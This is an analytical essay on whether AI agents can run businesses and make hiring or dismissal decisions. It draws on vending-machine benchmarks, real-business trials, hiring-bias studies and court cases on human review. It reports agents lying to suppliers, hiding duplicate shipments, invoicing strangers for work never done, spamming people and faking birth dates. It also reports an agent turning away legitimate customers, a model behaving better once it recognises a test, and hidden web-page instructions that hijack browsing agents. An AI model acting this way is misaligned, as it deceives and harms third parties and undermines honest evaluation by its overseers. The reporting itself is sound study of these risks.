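*Vending-Bench 2*, a description of the test by the research group Epoch AI, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000. The best model makes about a quarter of that. Andon Labs' trend line for leading Western models rises by $822 a month. At that pace, the models would need almost five more years to close the gap, though AI progress is often not linear. Andon Labs calculated the $63,000 rather than measuring it by having a person play for a simulated year, so a real person might well earn less.

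For reliability, the spread between runs matters more than the average. Andon Labs reports a margin of plus or minus $1,074 around Astra's average, or about 7%, compared with 19% for Opus 5. Whether that margin is a standard deviation or a standard error, it is too small for any of Astra's five runs to have ended in a loss. This is a large improvement on 2025, when every model had some runs that failed. But five runs can't rule out rare disasters. An agent that went bankrupt 45% of the time would still have a 5% chance of avoiding bankruptcy in all five.

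Newer models are not always better at running a shop. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports an average of $9,235 for Opus 5.5, almost $2,000 less than its predecessor. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, came only 12th in November with $9,628. According to Andon's explanation, relayed by 新智元, Fable placed small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods.

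The final balance also leaves out how the model treated other people. On day six of one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda. It told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused, and the competitor matched that price. GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428, also lied to suppliers and kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. Yet Andon Labs says GPT-6 Astra never lied, and Astra had the best score at the time, so a model can score well without cheating anyone.

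Fable 5.2 also identified the simulation as a test. It recalled from the benchmark's paper how the simulation sets demand, and it interpreted a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as possible test questions. Andon thinks the resulting caution explains only part of the model's low score.

Such awareness can also make a model look better than it is. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured how often models took a forbidden shortcut in a task designed to tempt them. Telling the model in one added line that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. These are quick, tentative results from a single environment, but if they hold up, a shop owner can't assume that an agent that behaved well in a simulation will behave as well with a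 real bank account.

### Businesses without customers

In a simulation, customers turn up at the machine by themselves. Real businesses have to find them, and agents have done badly at that.

In July 2026 Bottleneck Labs, a research group, gave GPT-5.6 Sol $350 and 24 hours to grow the business of a working iPhone app with 61 users. According to the group's *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent made several sensible changes to the app and then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach the public. It ended with 66 users, $250.50 and no new revenue. The headline loss of $447 is much larger than the $99.50 fall in the balance, presumably because it includes the cost of running the model.

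Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a second, more damaging experiment, in which seven models each received $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned anything, and almost all put themselves to sleep for most of the experiment. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, and it then began sending strangers invoices for work it had not done. The researchers voided the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them.

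The seven agents spent only about $360 of their $2,100 on transactions, but running the models cost around $2,800, and strangers could have lost over $12,000 if they had paid. An owner who looked only at the agents' bank accounts, or who didn't count the strangers' possible losses, would have thought the experiment fairly cheap.

In late November Andon Labs ran a larger test with newer models and stricter rules. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. They had bank accounts, debit cards, web hosting and email, but they could not contact people uninvited and had to deliver within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money. The table combines Faisal's figures with the losses of individual businesses from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

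| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It spent $65 per business on advertising, asked for human help 21 times and turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly. Fable made nearly all the sales but lost more than twice as much as Astra. Its funeral-programme business took in $338 from two orders but had the largest loss of all 15 businesses.

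The losses themselves show little, because three days is a very short time for a business and many human founders would also have had losses by then. The purchase rate is more informative. According to Faisal, 1.7% of the clicks on Fable's advertisements led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. The comparison is rough because the products differ, but it suggests that Fable paid to attract the right visitors and then lost more than half of the buyers a human would have kept.

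Physical premises seem to help. PYMNTS reported in May that business was booming at Mona's café in Stockholm two weeks after the agent took over. Passers-by can find a café without an advertising campaign, although some of Mona's early customers must have come to see the AI.

### Accounts, analysis and other office work

Much of managing money is desk work, such as checking invoices, keeping accounts and comparing investments. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) advertises Fable 5.2 as a new high point in finance. That claim is compatible with the model's 12th place among simulated shopkeepers, because the two tasks differ. A financial analysis takes hours and produces a document that somebody can check before any money moves, whereas running a shop goes on for months and each order depends on earlier ones that may not have been checked.

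Models with strong benchmark results can still fall short at real work, even when the task is to produce a document. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that scored highest on its index of AI capabilities.

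Those tasks came from a research group, however. Many tasks in a finance department are more repetitive and have a total that must match, which makes mistakes easier to catch.

### Which failures newer models have reduced

Newer models seem harder to talk out of money, though the evidence is indirect. In 2025 Claudius gave discounts to anyone who asked. In the 2026 simulations, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 refused refunds that customers asked for. So some models now give away too little instead of too much, which protects the owner's account at the customers' expense.

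Agents that browse the web, including those that shop with a user's card, face a related danger. A seller can hide instructions in a web page, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* cites Google's figure that such attacks on its model succeeded 0.0% of the time in one benchmark. That is an excellent result, but the benchmark used attacks that somebody had already thought of. The Journal's reporters improvised theirs, so repeating their experiment with a current model would be a better check.

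Agents' memory has improved less. The best models now work steadily through a whole simulated year, while those of early 2025 forgot their orders. But Luna lost its handbook in 2026, and Andon still listed poor memory among Fable 5.2's weaknesses in November. Better software around the model can make up for some of this. Keeping reminders and purchase costs visible at all times helped Claudius a lot, and doing the same with the handbook might have helped Luna.

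Agents still invent facts, but some now do so deliberately. Claudius seems to have mistaken its imaginary payment account for a real one, and it once discussed restocking with an Andon employee who did not exist. Opus 5.5, by contrast, used the true prices to make up false price histories. To separate lies from memory errors, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up deliberately. Giving the model better information will not prevent such lies, since it already has the facts.

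Models differ a lot here, even within one generation. In the November test, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Fable 5.2 refused to enter one because that would have been a false statement about identity.

Agents have improved least at acting without being prompted, and test results may even encourage inaction. Claudius ignored a chance to make an $85 profit on soft drinks, Luna did nothing about late arrivals, and Meta's Muse slept for over 40 of its 72 hours in Bottleneck's experiment. Astra then came first in Andon's test without selling anything. Doing nothing can be right when every available business would lose money, but an owner who ranks agents only by how little they lose will end up choosing one that does no business.

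### A standard that an agent could pass

Nobody is reliable at every job that involves money, so a useful standard has to name a job and a limit on losses. For a shop the size of Andon Market, it might require a less than 1% chance that the agent's own mistakes lose more than $1,000 in any month. The agent would have to meet this standard with some customers trying hard to cheat it. After subtracting the cost of running the model, it should also earn roughly what a competent manager would over the same period with the same premises and budget, without deceiving anyone.

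The 1% limit is the hardest part to verify. To show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit, an agent needs about 300 independent months in a row without such a loss, which would take 25 years in one shop. Three hundred shops could supply those months in four weeks, but the months would not be independent if the same trick or software fault reached every shop.

Simulations are quicker. Andon Labs reports that a simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol, so 300 runs would cost about $31,000. With GPT-6 Astra, at $810 a run, they would cost $243,000. Either sum is small for a company that wants to sell agents to thousands of shops. The company should then compare the results with records from real shops, because some models behave differently when they detect a test.

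By this standard, no agent has yet shown that it can run a business unattended. In the longest real trials, humans checked purchases or stepped in, and the unattended trials lasted days and lost money.

Agents are already good enough to place routine stock orders and set prices, within a spending cap and with suppliers the owner knows. A model that turns $500 into more than $15,000 must be getting far more than half of its orders right, and the returnable stock order required only half. Claudius's second phase, which involved real goods, also supports this, although people approved the purchases.

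The case against delegation has a problem because two of its premises use "money" in different senses. Premise 1 is true when it compares dismissals and evictions with small, capped money decisions, most of which agents now make well. Premise 3 is true of running a whole business, including its leases and loans. Opponents of delegation can't rely on agents failing an easier test of ordinary purchases, because many would pass. The stronger argument is that an employer would learn very little from a pass about whether the agent should dismiss anyone.

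## Whether skill with money predicts sound judgement about people

When an agent has run a shop at a profit for a year, its owner may be tempted to let it handle the staff as well. When it has lost money for a year, the owner may think the staff should be kept well away from it. Both reactions assume a connection between the two skills, and "money first" could rest on any of three versions of it:

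- Skill with money is *necessary* for livelihood decisions. An agent without it can't make them well, so failing with money rules the agent out.
- Skill with money is *sufficient*. An agent that has it will also judge people well, so succeeding with money qualifies the agent.
- Skill with money is *evidence*. Success makes good judgement about people more likely and failure makes it less likely, but neither settles the matter.

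People who say "it can't even run a till" usually mean that skill with money is necessary for sound judgement about people. The modest form of premise 4 is only that an employer can't presume good judgement in an agent that fails with money. But unless the two skills are connected, the employer can't presume it in an agent that succeeds with money either.

### Weaknesses that spoil both

Running a shop and supervising its staff call for some of the same abilities. TechFeed lists three that an AI boss needs: remembering things for months, checking its own rules without being told to, and stepping in unprompted. An agent that orders stock needs them too. According to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*, Luna often reordered products that didn't sell and replied "no worries" to staff who were late. Luna should have changed what it did next in response to both the poor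 sales and the lateness, but it didn't.

Luna also granted days off that forced the shop to close, and offered to lend an employee money. Both could come from a single weakness, a tendency to give people whatever they ask for, rather than from kindness to staff combined with carelessness about money. Claudius showed the same tendency with discounts. In a decision about dismissal, an agent with this weakness would probably favour the manager, who writes its instructions.

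Some livelihood decisions also depend on correct arithmetic. Michigan and Australia wrongly accused people of fraud or of owing money because their systems averaged incomes. A landlord's AI agent that credits a rent payment to the wrong flat may file to evict a tenant who owes nothing. Decisions like these require competent bookkeeping, which is a much narrower skill than running a business. Claude Fable 5.2 did poorly in the simulated vending business because it placed small orders at high prices, a failing that has no bearing on whether it can read a rent ledger.

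### What a profit figure leaves out

A fair dismissal requires more than an accurate record. The employer has to hear the worker's side, weigh any excuse, treat the worker like colleagues with the same record, and obey the law. An agent that does none of this may barely reduce the shop's profit, because replacing a wrongly dismissed cashier costs little.

*From Hire to Fire* describes a driver for Amazon's delivery service who had performed highly for years when an automated system abruptly shut down the driver's account in 2021. The driver complained and received generic, automated replies. Few companies are as good at making money from logistics as Amazon, but the driver still did not get a hearing.

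Weighing excuses is a separate difficulty. In *Judge AI*, Posner (2026) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American judges and on law students. Participants decided a case modelled on a real war-crimes trial, with versions that varied how sympathetic the defendant was and how strong the relevant precedent was. Like the students, who tend to decide more mechanically than judges, GPT-4o followed the precedent and gave little weight to sympathy. Some workers would welcome that, since a manager swayed by sympathy may also be swayed by charm, but a worker who is late because of chemotherapy needs somebody to notice that the rule was not written for such a case.

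Yet GPT-4o, which applied the rules strictly in a courtroom, was among the models most reluctant to dismiss the worker in Andon's replays. Andon's sample was small, so the contrast may not hold up. If it does, a model's strictness doesn't carry over from one judgement about people to another, and skill at pricing soft drinks seems even less likely to carry over to such judgements.

### A habit that works for stock

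Some habits that help an agent in business could make it a worse judge of people. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a hiring game that researchers from Princeton and the University of Chicago gave to language models. Players assigned candidates to jobs, then learned whether each hire had succeeded. The candidates came from four invented ethnic groups, and all were equally likely to succeed in any job. People who had played the game earlier still formed biases. If a doctor from one group failed, they avoided hiring another doctor from that group. The models were more likely than people to develop such biases.

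Suppose 70% of hires succeed whatever their group, and a player tries one candidate from each of four groups and gives up on any group whose first candidate fails. The chance of giving up on at least one group for no good reason is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. As long as one group remains, the mistake will never show in the player's results, because the remaining candidates are just as good.

For a shop, dropping a brand of candle after one bad week is harmless and often sensible. An agent that treats people the same way will discriminate, and rewarding it for profit won't correct that.

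An agent that learns to follow the firm's accounts more closely may also become more willing to dismiss people, because those accounts leave out what the worker loses. GPT-6 Astra was honest with its simulated suppliers, which suggests that a profitable agent need not be a bad employer. But its profits in that simulation did not depend on how it treated any staff.

### How language models choose whom to hire

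Researchers have tested language models on hiring much more than on any other personnel decision. The simplest method is to change only the applicant's name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this with 14 models, giving each one 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs in the United States. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

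GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose white applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than Black applicants, a somewhat larger gap than the 1.6 points among human employers in the earlier experiment with 83,000 applications. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no clear gap or one in favour of Black applicants. The largest such gap was 3.01 points, for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

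Many individual decisions still changed with the applicant's name, even though the small average gap makes the problem look nearly solved. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. The average gap implies that about 2,180 of these differences favoured the Black applicant and 1,460 the white one, so most of them cancelled out in the average. That doesn't help someone who missed an interview because of their name. The steadiest model, Gemma 4 31B, gave different answers in only 547 pairs, about 2%.

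Gao and colleagues used a very plain prompt, which can hide bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller models, partly on about 110 real résumés from IT workers. They changed the names and told the models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, this instruction worked. Then they added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. With text from Meta's careers page, the three larger models favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points, and the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever such details produced a bias, it favoured Black and female applicants.

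The bias was also hard to predict. Asking the three larger models to reason before answering removed it in the Meta setting, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Karvonen and Marks also read Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning on 63 résumés where its decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, and the reasoning never mentioned either. They kept the gap below 2.5 points by editing a model's internal representation of race and gender while it ran, but this requires access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents a model from a large developer doesn't have.

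### Better judgement and more bias from the same training

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) come closest to testing whether more competent models are also fairer. They had 29 models choose among candidates for 177 occupations. Twenty of the models had gone through alignment, the training that adapts a model to human norms and preferences, and nine had not. The table shows how much more or less often aligned models favoured each group over otherwise identical candidates, next to results from experiments on human employers.

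| Candidates | Human employers | Aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 4% more | 13% more |
| Black, compared with white | 32% less | 9% more |
| Disabled, compared with non-disabled | 41% less | 6% less |

Supporters of parity with humans can fairly point out that the models came much closer than human employers to equal treatment on race and disability. But the models favored women over men by more than human employers did.

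The more important result for premise 4 comes from ten pairs of models that differed only in whether they had been through alignment. Alignment made qualifications count three to five times as much in the models' decisions, so the models became much better at telling strong candidates from weak ones. But it also increased the advantages of women and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the penalty for disability. If models can get better at judging qualifications while treating candidates less equally, getting better at judging stock doesn't guarantee that they will treat people equally.

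The disability penalty is probably the most worrying of these for dismissals, because an illness can cause the very absences that an attendance rule punishes. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025), Kamruzzaman and Kim found that models preferred candidates who said they had no disability to otherwise identical candidates who disclosed one. The models often marked down candidates who chose not to say, too, so a worker can't reliably escape the penalty by keeping quiet.

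Wang and colleagues also found that aligned models penalised women, Black candidates and disabled candidates further when a profile lacked work experience. The models apparently filled the gap with expectations about the group. This gives some support for a link between the two skills, since an agent that keeps patchy records, as Luna did, may treat staff less equally as a result.

### The manager's wording and the worker's

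A manager's wording of a job advertisement can also change how a model scores candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the language of job advertisements and had six freely downloadable models, including Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1, score the candidates. Wording that stressed drive and independence lowered women's scores, with an effect of 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every comparison goes the same way. Wording that stressed cooperation partly reversed this. Coded language that hinted at excluding some groups lowered non-white candidates' scores, with larger effects of 0.65 to 0.76.

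The main cause was an explicit label stating the candidate's group, so removing the label should help, but it won't always be enough. When Karvonen and Marks deleted the names and added membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges. An employee's file contains many more clues to group membership, including requests for religious holidays and parental leave.

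Who wrote a text also affects how models judge it. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models consistently preferred résumés they had written to those written by people, even after accounting for quality. The preference was stronger in larger models, which are usually more capable. If an employer used a model to decide disciplinary cases, a worker who had that model draft their defence might do better than a colleague who gave the same excuse in their own words.

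None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, and the clean result for GPT-5.4-mini suggests that some of the gaps may have closed. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that an audit's design can affect its result about as much as demographic bias does. So a developer who reports that its model is fair has shown this only for one set of prompts.

### Dismissals and homes

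The hiring results apply only partly to dismissals. A recruiter compares strangers from short documents, whereas a manager considering a dismissal has months of records, an accusation and a person who can answer it. Andon's replays are almost the only public test of models on a dismissal, and they all concern the same worker.

Research on housing is thinner still, although *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports that language models already screen tenants' messages and summarise their applications. It also describes racial discrimination by people who do this work. In a recent test in Toronto, Black applicants got positive replies nearly 12 percentage points less often than white applicants. In older American tests, landlords rarely refused Black renters outright but showed them fewer flats and told them less. An audit that counted only an AI agent's refusals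 would miss this kind of discrimination. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of how models decide on evictions.

### The bookkeeper and the supervisor

Suppose an agent keeps a café's accounts perfectly, never overpays a supplier and has made a profit two years running. It warns every employee after the third late arrival, but when it decides whether to dismiss someone, it excuses lateness caused by a childcare problem more readily than lateness caused by a flare-up of a chronic illness. Under a "money first" rule, this agent would be the first to get authority over staff, and no one could tell from its accounts that this was a mistake.

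A second agent, running another café, orders a fifth more pastries than customers will buy and has replaced a coffee machine that worked. But it asks employees for their side before warning them, applies the same standard to everyone, and changes its mind when someone shows it a hospital letter. A rule that agents must manage money reliably first would bar it from making decisions about staff. The owner could instead cap its spending and let it handle discipline, much as companies employ personnel managers without first requiring them to manage the company's finances.

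In the second case, if the overspending forces the café to cut jobs, the agent might choose fairly who is dismissed, but the cuts should never have been necessary. The owner should therefore not let the agent decide on redundancies because, unlike harassment complaints, they depend on the accounts.

The reason for the overspending matters too. An agent that orders too many pastries because it is optimistic about the weather may still be an excellent supervisor. If it orders too many because it forgets what it ordered yesterday, it will also forget warnings, and its fairness in one conversation won't last a year. (Luna resembles this supervisor, but letting everybody off is not the same as being fair.)

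The bookkeeper's case shows that skill with money is not sufficient for sound judgement about people. The supervisor's case shows that it isn't necessary either, except where the decision itself depends on accounts. An agent's record with money is still evidence about its judgement, and how strong that evidence is depends on why the agent failed to manage money reliably.

### Testing judgement about people directly

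Suppose 30% of agents are fit to decide on dismissals. Fit agents pass a test of business skill 80% of the time and unfit ones 60%, because the two skills overlap a little. An agent that passes then has a 36% chance of being fit, compared with 18% for one that fails. An employer should not let an agent decide on dismissals at either probability.

If we add a direct test that 90% of fit agents and only 2% of unfit agents pass, an agent that passes it has a 91% chance of being fit if it failed the business test, and a 96% chance if it passed. (This assumes that the results of the two tests are otherwise unrelated.) The business test result therefore makes little difference once there is a good direct test. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the limits of premise 4. The premise supports withholding power from an agent, even a profitable one, if nobody has tested its judgement about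 people, but it doesn't justify ignoring a good result on a direct test because the agent failed the business test.

Equal treatment is the easiest part to measure. Testers can take the file of a worker facing dismissal, change only the name, age or type of illness, and see whether the recommendation changes. They should count every change in either direction, because opposite changes can mostly cancel out in the average. They should also include the employer's own instructions and company details, because a model that is fair under a bare prompt may be unfair once these are added.

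Testing whether an agent hears the other side requires a different kind of case file, one that omits a decisive fact only the worker knows, such as a manager's spoken permission to start late. A good agent would ask the worker before recommending anything. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) points out that fairness studies of models largely overlook procedure, although it affects human judges, who may think less of people without a lawyer. A test could therefore present the same defence twice, once through a union representative and once in the worker's own clumsy words.

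To test how an agent handles excuses, testers could copy the experiment on judges and vary the strength of the rule and the strength of the excuse separately. A good agent would respond to both but ignore details that arouse sympathy without bearing on the decision. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a paper on the moral consistency of language models, includes a case in which an employee faces dismissal under a rigid policy despite sincere remorse and severe hardship. It breaks the moral argument down into logical statements, such as that dismissing this person would fail to treat them as an end in themselves. A tester could use the same method to check whether an agent accepts such a statement but still recommends dismissal.

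The test should also check for weaknesses that harm both kinds of work. Testers could repeat each file with hints for and against the worker, to see whether the hints change the agent's decision. They could also give the agent months of shift records without asking about lateness, to see whether it raises the matter itself.

Much of this would be quicker than testing an agent's business skill. Verifying that at most 1% of recommendations change would again take about 300 independent trials without a failure, but each trial needs only a pair of files, so testers could run them all in an afternoon. Establishing the right answers would take longer. Testers could start with cases that employment tribunals have already decided, although a model may remember the published ones. Experienced people could judge the rest without seeing one another's answers. Where they disagree, testers can still check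 the agent's consistency, but they can't count either answer as an error.

Invented files also need to be checked against real ones, which employers and software companies rarely share. Bommasani and colleagues say they are the first and only group to have independently studied hiring algorithms in use on a large scale. Dismissal files are more private than job applications, so an outside tester would probably need the employer's cooperation and the workers' consent.

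## Whether human approval is enough

An employer who lacks the case files to test an agent can take the much easier step of letting it recommend and having a manager decide. This is the most common reply to the argument. If a person makes every decision, the agent never holds the power that, under the four premises, it should not have, and it hardly matters whether it can run a shop.

The reply depends on the manager actually deciding, rather than approving whatever appears on the screen.

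### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an agent recommends dismissing a cashier for lateness. The manager who reviews the recommendation needs:

- information, including the attendance log and the cashier's own explanation, since the agent's summary will omit whatever the agent missed;
- time to read it;
- competence, such as knowing which absences the law protects;
- the power to refuse;
- no penalty for refusing, such as a reputation for holding things up.

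Signing requires none of these. A manager can sign 40 recommendations in ten minutes, and each one will be recorded as approved by a human.

Nevada's plan for unemployment benefit appeals shows how easily a human reviewer can end up approving rulings without checking them. *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), an article on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, describes a tool that would read hearing transcripts and documents and draft a ruling for a human referee. The aim was to cut the work "from three hours to five minutes". Much of the three hours presumably goes on writing, which a referee can safely hand over. But the transcript of a one-hour hearing would run to roughly 9,000 words, which nobody can read in five minutes.

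Under the plan, a referee who agrees with the draft signs it, while one who disagrees has to revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. The department may intend the investigation to improve the software, but a referee with a full caseload will notice that signing is less trouble.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

Uber closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that three of the four messages gave no details of what the driver had done. The drivers argued that software had dismissed them, in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

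Uber replied that the software only looked for signs of fraud, using dozens of rules, and that two members of the company's risk team then made the decision. Under internal protocols, they had to consider facts besides the software's output. According to WageIndicator's *UBER BV / Uber drivers*, the two had to be unanimous, and in March 2021 a court in Amsterdam accepted that this made the decision a human one. A spokesperson said at the time that Uber took deactivations extremely seriously, "with manual reviews by our specialist team" (UNLEASH, 2021). On paper, this procedure is more careful than that of most small employers.

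In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the ruling for three of the four drivers. It found that the human reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation given by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), a set of London barristers. According to the trade news site TaxiPoint, the staff had made their decisions from an office in Kraków without hearing from the drivers, and Uber had not made the staff's qualifications clear. Nor had Uber explained how the staff had influenced the outcome.

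The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account, which the court considered enough to make real human involvement plausible.

The court found that Uber had failed to show that its risk team had judged the three drivers at all, not that the team had judged them wrongly. Those three won and a fourth driver lost, and the difference was that Uber had spoken with the fourth. An interview doesn't guarantee fairness, since the manager may have already decided. But two reviewers who never speak to the accused can only check the company's software against its other records.

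The court also ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions, including which factors it had considered and how it had weighted them. Uber resisted, and by October 2023 it owed two drivers €584,000 in penalties, with another €4,000 added each day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the App Drivers & Couriers Union, which backed the case. The union says Uber had provided more information only about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic.

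In the Dutch legal commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) points out that the ruling limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. An employer that adds a genuine reviewer therefore has less to disclose, even if the decision was mostly automated. The driver whom Uber interviewed had as much reason as the others to ask why the software had flagged them, but lost the claim for that information too. Metikoš prefers the Austrian data protection authority's broader reading, under which partly automated decisions also qualify.

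Drivers for Ola, a rival company, brought a similar case. ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola* reports that in 2021 a court found no human involvement when Ola deducted money from one driver's earnings. Biber's *Between Humans and Machines* (2024) reports that the appeal court treated several processes at the two companies as automated decisions, including closing accounts, assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and scoring how likely each driver was to commit fraud.

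Human approval could hardly work for most of these decisions. A manager can review a dismissal, but nobody can usefully approve every fare, even though fares add up to a driver's income. In *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summons in a class action against Uber, the drivers' foundation Stichting WIE International claims that 48% of the drivers in its Dutch data earned less per hour under automated pay, losing €7,508 a year on average. These are one side's preliminary estimates, but if they are roughly right, a company could carefully review every dismissal and still take away a large part of its drivers' income without anyone approving it.

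### When a score is the decision

A German consumer was refused credit because of a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. He asked how the agency had calculated the score and wanted his data erased, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. SCHUFA appeared to have decided nothing, because it had only supplied the score and the bank had refused the loan.

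In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if whoever receives the score "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, keep or end a contract. A poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, companies could get around Article 22 of the GDPR by splitting the work between them, according to the passages quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. TLT's *Schufa case* explains that the customer would also be unable to get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

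An employer that rents an agent from a software company and dismisses nearly everyone the agent names is in much the same position as the bank. Under the ruling, the agent's recommendation would count as the decision, and the software company would have made it. It is less clear whether the same reasoning covers an agent that an employer runs itself, but the Uber case's test of whether the manager contributed anything already applies there.

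The court set no percentage of agreement that counts as drawing "strongly" on a system's output, and a percentage would be a poor test anyway. If an agent is right about 95 dismissals in every 100, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 95 times, but so will a bored one who rejects five at random. The agreement rate doesn't show whether the five rejected dismissals were the wrong ones.

### How often people accept wrong advice

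In the earlier example, an employer needed more than ten justified dismissals for every wrongful one. Suppose an agent recommends 100 dismissals, of which 80 are justified and 20 are not. To meet that ratio, a reviewer who approves all 80 justified dismissals must reject at least 13 of the other 20. If she also rejects 16 of the justified ones, as a cautious person might, she must reject at least 14. Whether human approval is enough therefore depends on the share of bad recommendations that reviewers catch, and few employers know that share.

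Experiments give very different figures for how often people follow incorrect AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 1,592 members of the public, who followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice, which is some evidence against rubber-stamping. But if the 9% is a share of all trials, including those in which the advice was correct, the public followed more than 9% of the incorrect advice.

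Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found much heavier reliance on AI in *No Thoughts Just AI*, a hiring experiment. They asked 528 people to choose candidates with help from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, people favoured that race too, up to 90% of the time.

The difference probably depends largely on who the reviewers are and what they have at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine instead of checking. Many of the nine tested paid online participants on tasks they knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on work like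 their own, and the other studies of this kind found much less bias.

A manager reviewing a dismissal is closer to the expert than to the online participant, which is a point in favour of approval. But managers are also busy. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work, or when they thought well of AI. Nevada's referees would face the same extra work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, notes that studies disagree about whether time pressure makes automation bias worse.

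Giving the reviewer the agent's reasons may not lead to better decisions. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice, whether it was right or wrong. People and the AI together were no more accurate than when people saw only the system's answer and its confidence level. Today's agents write far more persuasive explanations than the systems of 2021. A reviewer probably learns more from the attendance log than from the agent's explanation.

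Real reviewers can do badly even when they are officials doing their own job. Michigan reversed 44% of the findings that its fraud investigators took part in.

These studies mostly measure whether people accept bad advice. Reviewers also miss things that a system never mentions, such as the late arrivals that Luna didn't raise. *What is Human in Judgment?* acknowledges that its design leaves out this kind of error.

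### What delegating does to the person who delegates

Relying on human approval also assumes that the approver wants a fair result. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people ask for more dishonesty when a machine will carry it out.

Each participant saw the results of ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for every dot reported, so a liar could claim ten sixes. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others had to delegate the reporting to a machine, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

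- when they had to say what to report for each roll, about 75% were honest;
- when they trained the machine by choosing a set of example reports, about 50% were;
- when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% were.

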